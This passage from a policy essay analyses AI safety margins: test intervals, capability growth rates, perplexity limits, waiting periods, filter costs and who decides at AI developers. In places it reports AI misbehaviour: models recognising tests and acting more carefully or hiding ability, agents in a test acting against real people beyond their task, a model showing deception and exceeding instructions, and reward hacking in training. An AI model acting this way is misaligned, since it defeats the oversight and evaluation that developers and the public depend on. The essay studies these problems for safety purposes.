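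Anthropic made automatic checks the default on most of its plans and reported that they matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The software developer Simon Willison agreed that asking people to approve every few steps would not keep them safe, but noted that the automatic checks would still have let the action through in 11 per cent of cases. He worried more about attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads. A user's past sessions are poor evidence about that danger if nobody attacked during them.

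The growth in autonomy therefore seems to come from a mix of informal experience and habit. None of these usage figures measures how often the agent did harm, so they cannot show that the users who gave it more freedom were right to do so. The users with 750 sessions may also be unusually satisfied, because people who had a bad experience were more likely to stop using the agent.

### Which records carry over?

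A record carries over fully when the same system keeps doing the same tasks with the same tools and people keep checking its work. An owner whose agent has repaired software safely 3,000 times can reasonably check fewer repairs, as long as the owner could tolerate failures at the 0.1 per cent limit. Checking a random sample would keep the record informative. If the owner stops checking altogether, further tasks that appear clean will add no evidence of safety.

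A more capable successor should get only part of the credit for the old model's record. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, offer a conservative statistical method for using an old system's failures to assess a replacement that people believe is better. They note that engineers have long made such arguments about mechanical equipment, but that software brings extra difficulties. More simply, a developer could count each of the old model's 3,000 clean tasks as a fifth of a task for the new one. That would put an upper bound of 0.5 per cent on the new model's failure rate, and the new model would need to complete 2,400 clean tasks of its own to lower the bound to 0.1 per cent. The developer has to judge what fraction to use, and it should be smaller after a larger jump in capability.

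Aviation regulators had to make a similar judgement when Boeing introduced the 777, which had no service record. The FAA created a route to approval that replaced experience with evidence about the new aircraft. The current version, in the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, requires a manufacturer to show that it has corrected relevant problems from its earlier aircraft, test any new technology, and fly diversions of the maximum length on one engine. A manufacturer that combines most of these tests with some service experience needs only 15,000 engine-hours of that experience instead of 250,000. It uses the record of its earlier aircraft mainly to learn which faults to look for.

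An AI developer could do the same by turning every serious incident with an old model into a test for the new one, and by starting the new model with the old one's original permissions instead of its latest ones. These measures would provide little information about failures that the old model was too weak to cause. If the old model never broke into a defended network because it couldn't, that record is no reason to move the trigger for its successor closer to the capability threshold.

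## Do tests and test schedules keep up with faster progress?

When a model can do things its predecessors couldn't, their record is a poor guide, so the developer has to rely on tests. Those tests can fall behind by giving a wrong score or by giving the right score too late.

Testing has improved in several ways, but the most capable models have become harder to measure, and at least one leading developer seems to be progressing faster. If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, as METR estimates, six months of growth could exceed the company's old sixfold buffer.

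### Which way do test errors run?

Under-elicitation makes a score too low. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) suggests a way to estimate the shortfall. It gives two forecasts for each of three sets of tests, one for agents with little elicitation and one for agents whose tools, scaffolding and instructions researchers have optimised. A developer that can run only basic tests could add the gap between two such forecasts to its margin.

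Gains after testing have the same effect but are easier to allow for, because the developer can check how much its earlier models gained in the months after their tests.

A test is saturated when the best models answer almost everything correctly. It can then show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but it can't show how far above that level the model is. The reason is clearest in item response theory, a statistical method that puts models and questions on one scale. In a simple version, a model's chance of answering correctly is:

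P = 1/(1 + e^(D − C))

A model whose capability (C) equals the question's difficulty (D) gets half its answers right, and one whose capability is 2 points above the difficulty gets 88 per cent right. But going from 5 to 7 points above the difficulty raises the score only from 99.3 to 99.9 per cent, a difference that a few mistakes in the answer key would hide.

*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that developers justify releases partly by citing upper bounds on the risk, which makes saturation a problem for them. One remedy it considers is to test models on unsolved problems. Such tests would take longer to saturate, but a model that fails to solve a famous mathematics problem may still be able to help with an easier and more dangerous task. A developer can also treat a high score on a saturated test as a trigger for action, much as Anthropic did with its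 biology tests in 2025, and accept that it may act too early.

Some errors make scores too high. If a developer trains a model on tasks that closely resemble the tests, the model will look more capable than it is in other work. This error can't be relied on to cancel the ones that make scores too low, since it has a different cause and may affect different abilities.

A constant bias would be fairly harmless, because the developer could add the same correction to every score and its estimate of growth would still be right. A growing shortfall does more damage because it also makes progress look slower. Suppose a model's true score rises from 60 to 63 in three months, while the tests' shortfall grows from 1 point to 2.5. The measured score rises from 59 to 60.5, so the developer thinks the model is gaining half a point a month instead of one. It sets aside 2 points for the next four months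 when it needs 4, and it starts from a score that is 2.5 points too low. That leaves it 4.5 points short, more than half of the 7.33-point margin in the earlier example.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can distort tests of both ability and behaviour. A model that suspects it is being tested may hide what it can do and score too low on ability, or act more carefully than usual and score too well on behaviour. Either way, the developer overestimates the safety margin.

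Suppose a model takes a destructive action in a share r of real tasks, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of the tests, the developer measures:

measured failure rate = r(1 − a)

A model with a true failure rate of 2 per cent that recognises a fifth of the tests would have a measured rate of 1.6 per cent. A successor with the same true rate that recognised nine-tenths of them would have a measured rate of 0.2 per cent, so the developer would see an eightfold improvement when the true rate had not changed. Better recognition of tests could therefore explain some of the fall in the failure rates that Anthropic measured between its models, but the results do not show how much.

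A developer that knew the value of a could correct for it by dividing the measured rate by 1 − a. But the easiest cases to count are those in which the model writes that it suspects a test. A model may also recognise a test without writing so, and leaving out those cases makes the estimate of a too low and the correction too small.

Anthropic says in its policy that it can't guarantee it will keep meeting its recommended standard for misaligned systems, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

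Watching models more closely in use may not make up for weaker tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls a system monitorable to the extent that monitors can catch it when it does something undesirable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes testing that indicates several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*.

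This means the developer needs a wider margin to allow for both errors in its tests and failures of monitoring, which is one of the safeguards it would rely on after a model had passed a capability threshold.

### What has improved

Outside evaluators have gained better access. In May, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, criticised Anthropic's February Risk Report for relying on a survey about model use. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of problems with its sample size and with the detail and framing of its questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to automate it fully.

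Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and a large amount of other non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. However, METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research and development (R&D). If so, Anthropic had lost part of its safety margin before recognising it. An outside reviewer can catch that kind of mistake, but METR published its review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July.

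Developers have also improved their own checks. In its April risk update, Anthropic reported that its monitoring and alignment assessments were better than they had been for Claude Opus 4.6. Before training Mythos Preview, the company looked for faults in its training tasks, such as ways to earn a reward without doing the work, and fixed many of them. It knew it had missed some, but had not measured how well the process worked. Without that measurement, a developer can reasonably believe its error has shrunk but can't say how many points it can take off the margin.

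Interpretability tools, which let researchers study a model's internal activity, could help with evaluation awareness because they don't depend entirely on the model's behavior. Anthropic took some reassurance from these tools in April, but described its interpretability work on recent models as limited.

Making tests safer can make their results less realistic. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes the changes AISI then made, including tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring of tests. These precautions are sensible, but an agent with less access may show less of what it can do, and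 a more closed environment may be easier to recognise as a test.

The incident also led AISI to pause its highest-risk cyber tests, and AISI could resume most of its testing only around the beginning of October. A developer that had planned to rely on those results would have gone longer between tests than it intended.

### How fast are models improving?

The margin formula needs a growth rate, and there are several recent estimates that measure different things.

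The most direct estimate covers a single company. METR's best guess in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's own capability index have been growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

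Some of METR's other calculations gave lower estimates, such as 1.4 when it included models from other developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not apply to more complex work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

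METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to help from AI. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in the discussion thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused that. Anthropic's models show a similar change in late 2025, so the company may have got the same benefit from reasoning models later.

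If Anthropic got a one-time boost from a new kind of training, its models may keep improving at the higher speed without accelerating further. If AI is instead speeding up the research, each new model could speed up work on the next, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the coming year. A developer should allow for the doubled rate in either case, and for further acceleration if it thinks it plausible that AI is speeding up the research.

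The research group Epoch AI tracks progress across the industry with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks into one score. It estimates that the best models gained about 8 points a year until 2024 and have gained roughly 14 or 15 a year since. Because the score combines many kinds of tests, a particular dangerous ability can improve much faster or slower than the index.

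The largest acceleration appears in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text or code after its first stage of training. A common form is log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If it always gave the right token a probability of one-half, its log-perplexity would be 0.69 and its perplexity would be 2. Lower values of both measures are better.

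OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave to the right token rose by about 2 per cent a year before the change and 17 per cent a year after it.

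The sevenfold figure is probably a poor forecast of future progress. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If that is right, the rate should fall when the backlog runs out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample of code was small and that the curve's shape might be a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is. But even a single burst uses up the safety margin while it lasts, and a developer who scheduled tests by the 2022 to 2025 rate would have tested too rarely in 2026.

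Capability indices did not show the same break in trend. The Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. A model may therefore predict text much better without gaining as much on tests that allow it to reason at length.

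Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude from tests of public models that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Together these trends require a wider safety margin, because they increase both its growth term and its error term.

### What a six-month gap covers

In the illustration from Anthropic's policy, effective compute grows ninefold a year at the baseline rate. The company defines doubling as two years of progress in one, so effective compute grows 81-fold a year at the doubled rate. Growth over six months is the square root of growth over a year, so it is threefold at the baseline rate and ninefold at the doubled rate.

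A sixfold buffer covers threefold growth between tests with a factor of 2 to spare. It doesn't cover ninefold growth, because a model that fell just short of the trigger would reach 1.5 times the capability threshold by the next test. The table applies the same calculation to some of METR's figures. At k times the baseline pace, effective compute grows by a factor of 9^(k/2) in six months.

| Pace relative to baseline | Growth in six months | Months until a sixfold buffer runs out | Longest test interval that leaves a factor of 2 |
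|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0x | 9.8 | 6.0 months |
| 1.4 | 4.7x | 7.0 | 4.3 months |
| 1.9 | 8.1x | 5.2 | 3.2 months |
| 2 | 9.0x | 4.9 | 3.0 months |
| 3 | 27.0x | 3.3 | 2.0 months |

Six months of progress exceeds the buffer once the pace passes about 1.63 times the baseline. METR's main estimate is above that and its estimate for all developers is below it, so a cautious company would not count on a six-month schedule. The result is approximate because METR measured points on an index, and the table assumes each point corresponds to the same ratio of effective compute. The ninefold figure is only an illustration.

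Effective compute also grows more during a delay when progress is faster. It grows by a factor of 1.2 in a month at the baseline pace and 1.44 at the doubled pace. In the 113 days between 15 July and METR's review, it would have grown about twofold at the baseline pace and 3.9-fold at the doubled pace. Growth of 3.9-fold would have used up most of a sixfold buffer before anyone outside the company published a correction.

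A developer facing faster progress can test more often, but an assessment that takes eleven weeks, as METR's did, doesn't fit into a two-month interval. The developer could run quick automated tests every few weeks and reserve the slow ones for models that come close to a trigger. The quick tests would miss more, so the developer would need to lower the trigger to allow for their larger error.

### Which unit should a developer use?

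*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that when progress came mainly from larger training runs, regulators could track the chips and energy companies used and roughly predict how capable the next model would be.

The connection between training compute and capability has weakened. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) reports that most of the recent growth in capability came from better algorithms, and that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and has seen figures that the company does not publish.

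A safety margin measured in raw compute could miss large gains in algorithmic efficiency, as Anthropic's own illustration shows. In the baseline year, compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold combined gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a combined gain of 81 times (9 × 9). If compute still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient. A regulator who tracked only compute would see the same threefold increase in both years.

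Effective compute would reflect the difference, but the developer has to estimate how much its algorithms have improved. An estimate based on pretraining loss may miss what the model learns later. For example, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A margin measured in loss would have shown almost none of the gain, which equals about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate if those scores are on Epoch's scale.

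A benchmark index captures gains from both stages of training, but it becomes less informative as its tests saturate, and different versions of an index may not be comparable. Anthropic adapted Epoch's method for internal use and added many of its own benchmarks. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, too few results link the internal and public data to compare the two sets of scores directly. An outsider could not apply a limit of, say, 170 on Epoch's scale to Anthropic's.

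Anyone can measure calendar time, and no developer can manipulate it, but the same number of days covers more growth when progress is faster. The next table shows how two common ways of improving a model affect each unit.

| Unit | Algorithms three times as efficient, same compute | More reinforcement learning on the same pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw training compute | No change | Rises only by the compute added |
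| Effective compute | Rises threefold | Depends on the developer's method |
| Benchmark index | Rises unless the tests are saturated | Rises unless the tests are saturated |
| Perplexity | Falls | No change |
| Calendar time | No change | No change |

In a safety margin, the time needed to prepare safeguards is naturally measured in months, but the distance to a capability threshold is better measured with tests of the dangerous ability itself. A developer can use its latest growth rate to convert between the two. Loss can instead help the developer decide when to test. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so if loss falls suddenly, the developer could run its next tests earlier.

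### Should developers limit perplexity?

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a larger role for loss. Developers would agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

Under this proposal, pretraining progress would stop at the limit until the safeguards were ready. As long as the limit stopped all the capability growth that mattered, a ten-month delay would use up no more of the margin than a two-month delay.

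A limit on loss would not stop all faster progress. Kaplan objects that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic also points out that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems, and that developers could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

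In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress might continue under a limit. The study compared reasoning models that anyone can download and whose underlying models had the same perplexity. Their scores on Epoch's index still rose 52 per cent as fast as the best scores for such models overall (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent). At that rate, a margin that would normally last six months would last about 11.5 months, or 8 to 17 months across the interval. The result may not hold for the leading companies' private models, and companies might put more effort into other methods if a limit closed off pretraining.

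Gaming is a more serious problem when perplexity is used as a limit than when it is used as a research tool, because a developer under a limit gains from looking less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it would give that letter a probability of zero. Auditors would spot this trick at once, but they might struggle with subtler ones, such as training on data that makes the model's predictions worse without making it less useful.

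Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges. Developers' perplexity figures are hard to compare, they don't correspond to particular dangers, they leave out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could make the figures comparable by giving all developers the same test data. Relating perplexity to particular dangers is harder if the aim is to set a safety margin, because nobody can tell from a perplexity of 2 how close a model is to helping with a biological attack.

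Larsen and colleagues also warn about an "overhang", in which developers keep inventing better training methods that the limit stops them from using. When the limit ends, developers could apply them all at once. A developer that calculated its next margin from the slow growth under the limit would make it far too small. They still support the proposal, because a delay gives people more time and a first standard could be improved, but they would prefer a version that also restricted the build-up of unused methods.

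A perplexity limit seems most useful as a supplement to capability thresholds. It would slow one major source of capability growth and might give the tests time to catch up. It couldn't replace tests for dangerous abilities, because a model at the limit could still gain those abilities through later training.

### A wait before the next model

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that companies leave a margin of 60 to 90 days between training a much stronger model and using it to help build the next one. The wait is meant to slow the cycle in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

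The usefulness of the wait depends on what testers can finish during it. Anthropic's earlier policy allowed about a month for a full round of tests and a decision, which would fit into 60 days. An investigation as long as METR's, which took eleven weeks, would fit into 90 days but not 60. Anthropic has so far committed to only 14 days, as an experiment. That is much longer than the 24 hours it held Mythos Preview back from general internal use, but shorter than the month its earlier policy allowed.

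The 14-day commitment, as quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, rules out only research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. Staff could apparently still use the new model for other work. That could help expose bad behaviour, because the worst behaviour of Mythos Preview appeared only in long and varied use. But it also means the wait gives little protection against harm the model might do inside the company in the meantime.

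Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and wants developers to stop rather than slow down. Häggström starts by assuming that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of ability. If each generation brought a separate 14-day wait, the waits would total 84 days.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the proposal in a mathematical model of how AI might speed up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect was small because researchers kept using the best AI model they were already allowed to use, which was only slightly behind the new one. The 126-day delay is about a third of a year, whereas Amodei had argued in an earlier essay that an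 extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

These figures depend on the model's assumptions, and they measure how much the wait slows progress overall. A wait could still be worthwhile if it let testers find a fault in one AI model before that model helped to train another. For this purpose, completing the tests matters more than the number of days. A company could keep the restriction in place for at least 60 days, and for longer if the test results were not yet in.

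## What does a wide margin cost, and who may narrow it?

While a developer waits for test results, nobody benefits from the new model. Wide margins can also block harmless requests, use up staff time and computing power, and let less careful companies get ahead. Many of these drawbacks affect the developer itself, which gives it a reason to narrow the margin, so it matters who else has to agree to narrowing it.

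### Delayed benefits

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The company found high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what people had asked without checking back, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, missed out on a model that could do more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

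The people who lose from a wide safety margin are easy to overlook. If a model does harm, reporters can find the victims, but a patient who would have been treated a month earlier with the model's help will never know. A company that hears only from people its models have harmed will tend to be too cautious.

In this case the delay was short. Users still had OpenAI's existing models, and the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). Part of the lost benefit was also doubtful, because GPT-6.1 Astra was attractive partly for needing less supervision, and a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions needs more.

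If every release came a month late but development continued, users would always be one month behind, or a little over one point on Epoch's index at the recent rate of progress. The delays would add up only if each one also slowed work on the next model.

### Harmless requests

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters for questions about biology, computer security and the development of advanced AI. When a filter flags a chat user's question, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) estimated that the filters flagged roughly 5 per cent of ordinary queries, and called the range of biological questions they caught "sometimes comically" broad.

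The help that the filter blocks could be very valuable. In a planning exercise that Anthropic ran with Mythos 5, the less restricted version, teams of two biologists had 16 hours to develop strategies and laboratory protocols. Expert graders thought the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools. A vaccine researcher whose questions set off the filter loses some of that speed.

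The same exercise shows why Anthropic wanted the filter. Two of the three teams of general biologists did better than all three teams of specialists, which suggests that the model made up for the general biologists' lack of specialist knowledge. It might do the same for somebody trying to make a weapon.

Whether a strict filter is worth its cost depends on how much harm the blocked requests would do. Suppose 100 of every million requests are dangerous, and a developer can choose between two settings:

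| Filter | Requests blocked | Dangerous requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50,000 | 99 | 49,901 |
| Loose | 10,000 | 90 | 9,910 |

The strict setting stops nine additional dangerous requests and blocks about 40,000 additional harmless ones, or roughly 4,400 for each dangerous one. If an unnecessary block costs a user $1, the strict setting is worthwhile when the average dangerous request would do more than $4,400 of harm. The harm from helping with a biological weapon would easily exceed that amount, unlike the harm from helping with a minor prank.

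thezvi makes a further point in Anthropic's defence. The company did not think it could safely offer the model without strict filters, so the realistic alternative to losing Fable 5 on 5 per cent of queries was losing it on all of them. The wide margin in the filters let Anthropic release the model sooner.

Anthropic also tried hiding one of its safeguards so that it would affect fewer harmless requests. The company planned to make the model less effective on certain requests about developing advanced AI without telling the user, and expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. A hidden filter can be narrower than a visible one because attackers don't learn when they have set it off, which makes it harder to practise getting past it. Users were furious that the company might secretly weaken their results, and Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours. It warned that the visible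 replacement would block more harmless requests while the company improved its filters.

That was probably the right choice. If 3 per cent of queries left users wondering whether Anthropic had tampered with the answer, the hidden filter would have caused suspicion a hundred times as often as it acted. Users can work around a visible block or complain about it.

A developer can also reduce the burden of a wide margin by giving trusted users more freedom. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three levels of access, with identity checks and records of use for the more capable systems. A biologist at a known laboratory could get help that the developer still withholds from anonymous users. Because the developer relies on vetting rather than a wide margin for the biologist, it has to guard against stolen accounts and dishonest insiders.

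### Staff time and computing power

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives unusually specific figures for the time and computing power its precautions took. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold. The company also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. With a fixed supply of chips, it would be able to run about 17 per cent less of that activity.

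Some of the paused work was probably useful for safety, since researchers need to run advanced models to study them. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved projects into more secure environments.

However, part of the disruption came from acting late. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run that involved tools. After the incident, it had to stop projects, check them one by one and strengthen their security while researchers waited. Building the safeguards earlier would still have involved the expense of monitoring, but it might have avoided some of the interruption.

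Frequent testing can also make the tests worse, which was Anthropic's reason for moving from three-month to six-month intervals. But the round of tests that benefited from extra time finished only three days late. That supports letting testers finish their work, but it is weak evidence for doubling the interval.

### Ground lost to rivals

Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. When it published this argument, the company said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

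The loss grows with the length of the pause. In Anthropic's illustration, where effective compute grows ninefold a year, a rival would gain about 9 per cent during a two-week pause, or about 18 per cent if progress were twice as fast. During a six-month pause, the rival's effective compute would grow threefold at the first pace and ninefold at the second. The argument is therefore much stronger against long pauses than against short ones.

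Another weakness of the argument against slowing down when rivals might be reckless is that every company can believe it is the careful one. If three companies each refuse to slow down because the other two might be reckless, all three will race, even if each would have preferred a wider margin. In August, OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research, but did not estimate how far it had fallen behind.

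### The case for fixing the margin

These costs put pressure on a developer to find reasons why its margin is too wide. A fixed margin is harder to justify narrowing than one calculated from estimates. If a developer using the earlier formula persuades itself that its model is gaining half a point a month instead of one, its calculated margin falls from 7.33 points to 5.33. If it had promised to keep a 10-point margin, the optimistic estimate would not have changed the margin it had to keep.

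Outsiders can also check a fixed margin more easily. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that companies often use private tests, so others cannot tell whether a model has passed a threshold. If a company promises a 60-day wait, anyone who knows the starting date can count the days. A promised margin of 10 points on a private test is much harder to check, because the company itself measures the model's score.

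The third advantage, resistance to pressure, depends on who can change the promise. Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objected that the new version broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky answered such complaints in advance in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic had specifically warned in the old policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

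The policy allowed the change, but people still had reason to expect that the company would not make it. A company that wants outsiders to rely on a fixed margin should state how it could change the margin as prominently as it states the number.

The main weakness of a fixed compute threshold is that models below it can become more capable as methods improve. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, required reports above 10^26. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's illustration. After three years, a developer could get the abilities that once took 10^26 operations with about 3.7 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold.

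Because compute becomes a poorer guide to capability as algorithms improve, Toh and Jain recommend using it only to set a minimum level of control, and giving more weight to tests of dangerous abilities.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes another solution. All companies would accept a common minimum and a shared way of measuring it, though any company could be stricter. But the paper's attempt to work out the details shows how difficult this would be. The evidence on biological risk was too thin to support a number. For computer security, OpenAI has two thresholds and Google DeepMind has one, while the study found that Anthropic had dropped the category from its policy. Regulators can't require all three companies to stay the same distance below a threshold that one of them doesn't have.

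### How competition enters the rules

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy lists the company's own plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry. Once AI can automate AI research, for example, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal their models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises to pursue ambitious security research, keep detailed records of its AI development and publish an account of the results. It expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, but says it cannot guarantee how safe such advanced AI would be.

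The policy also contains promises that depend on what competitors do. In the first two cases below, a "highly capable" model is one that has passed the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no rival soon will | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
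| All rivals with highly capable models, or about to have them, can strongly argue that they have contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay if necessary |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These promises may already apply, because Anthropic said in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected.

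The table includes no promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind. That may be the most dangerous situation, since both companies would be under pressure to move quickly. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the table does not cover, but outsiders could not hold it to a pause because it has promised only to consider one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

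The last condition prevents some races to the bottom. If two companies followed it, neither could drop below the other. But a third company without such a rule could release a poorly protected model, and the other two could then move down towards its level.

The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks. Suppose the careless release adds 10 units of risk, and each company that relaxes its safeguards adds 1 more. Each could reasonably call its own contribution small, but if five companies relaxed their safeguards, the total would rise from 10 to 15. To avoid this, a company would have to consider what would happen if every competitor used the same argument.

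This wording comes from version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, without saying whether it would change this clause.

### Who decides?

At most AI companies, executives make the first decision. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and decide whether the company can go ahead, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals are already creating, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

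To change the policy itself, Anthropic needs its board's approval and has to consult the trust, but does not need the trust's consent. So although the trust could block a report that relied too heavily on competitors' behaviour, it could not use that power to stop the board from rewriting the rule.

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded another part of this system, its preparedness team, in July, but OpenAI said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders need to know whether the team still exists because independence does little to help a decision-maker if nobody has the time and skill to supply good evidence.

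Executives know more about their models than anyone else and can act within hours. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that they sometimes choose caution even when it hurts their company. But they may also have to judge whether the company has followed its own rules. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company must halt development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached that level. Eleven days later, some Astra training met the company's new security requirements, while many other projects remained paused. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold and described stronger safeguards for its release. Those safeguards may have been adequate, but OpenAI was judging them against its own standard.

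Outside reviewers can find mistakes that a company would prefer to overlook. Anthropic must get an outside review if a report covers highly capable models and leaves out information that an independent researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve them. But the reviewers can only comment, and they have 30 days after receiving the report, which may reach them up to a week after the board gets it. A review could arrive more than a month after the executives made their decision. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board considers a report.

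OpenAI has brought outside assessors into the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors and sets out procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Working inside the company should help them see problems early. It also makes their independence more important, because an assessor that needs to be invited back may hesitate to publish an embarrassing finding.

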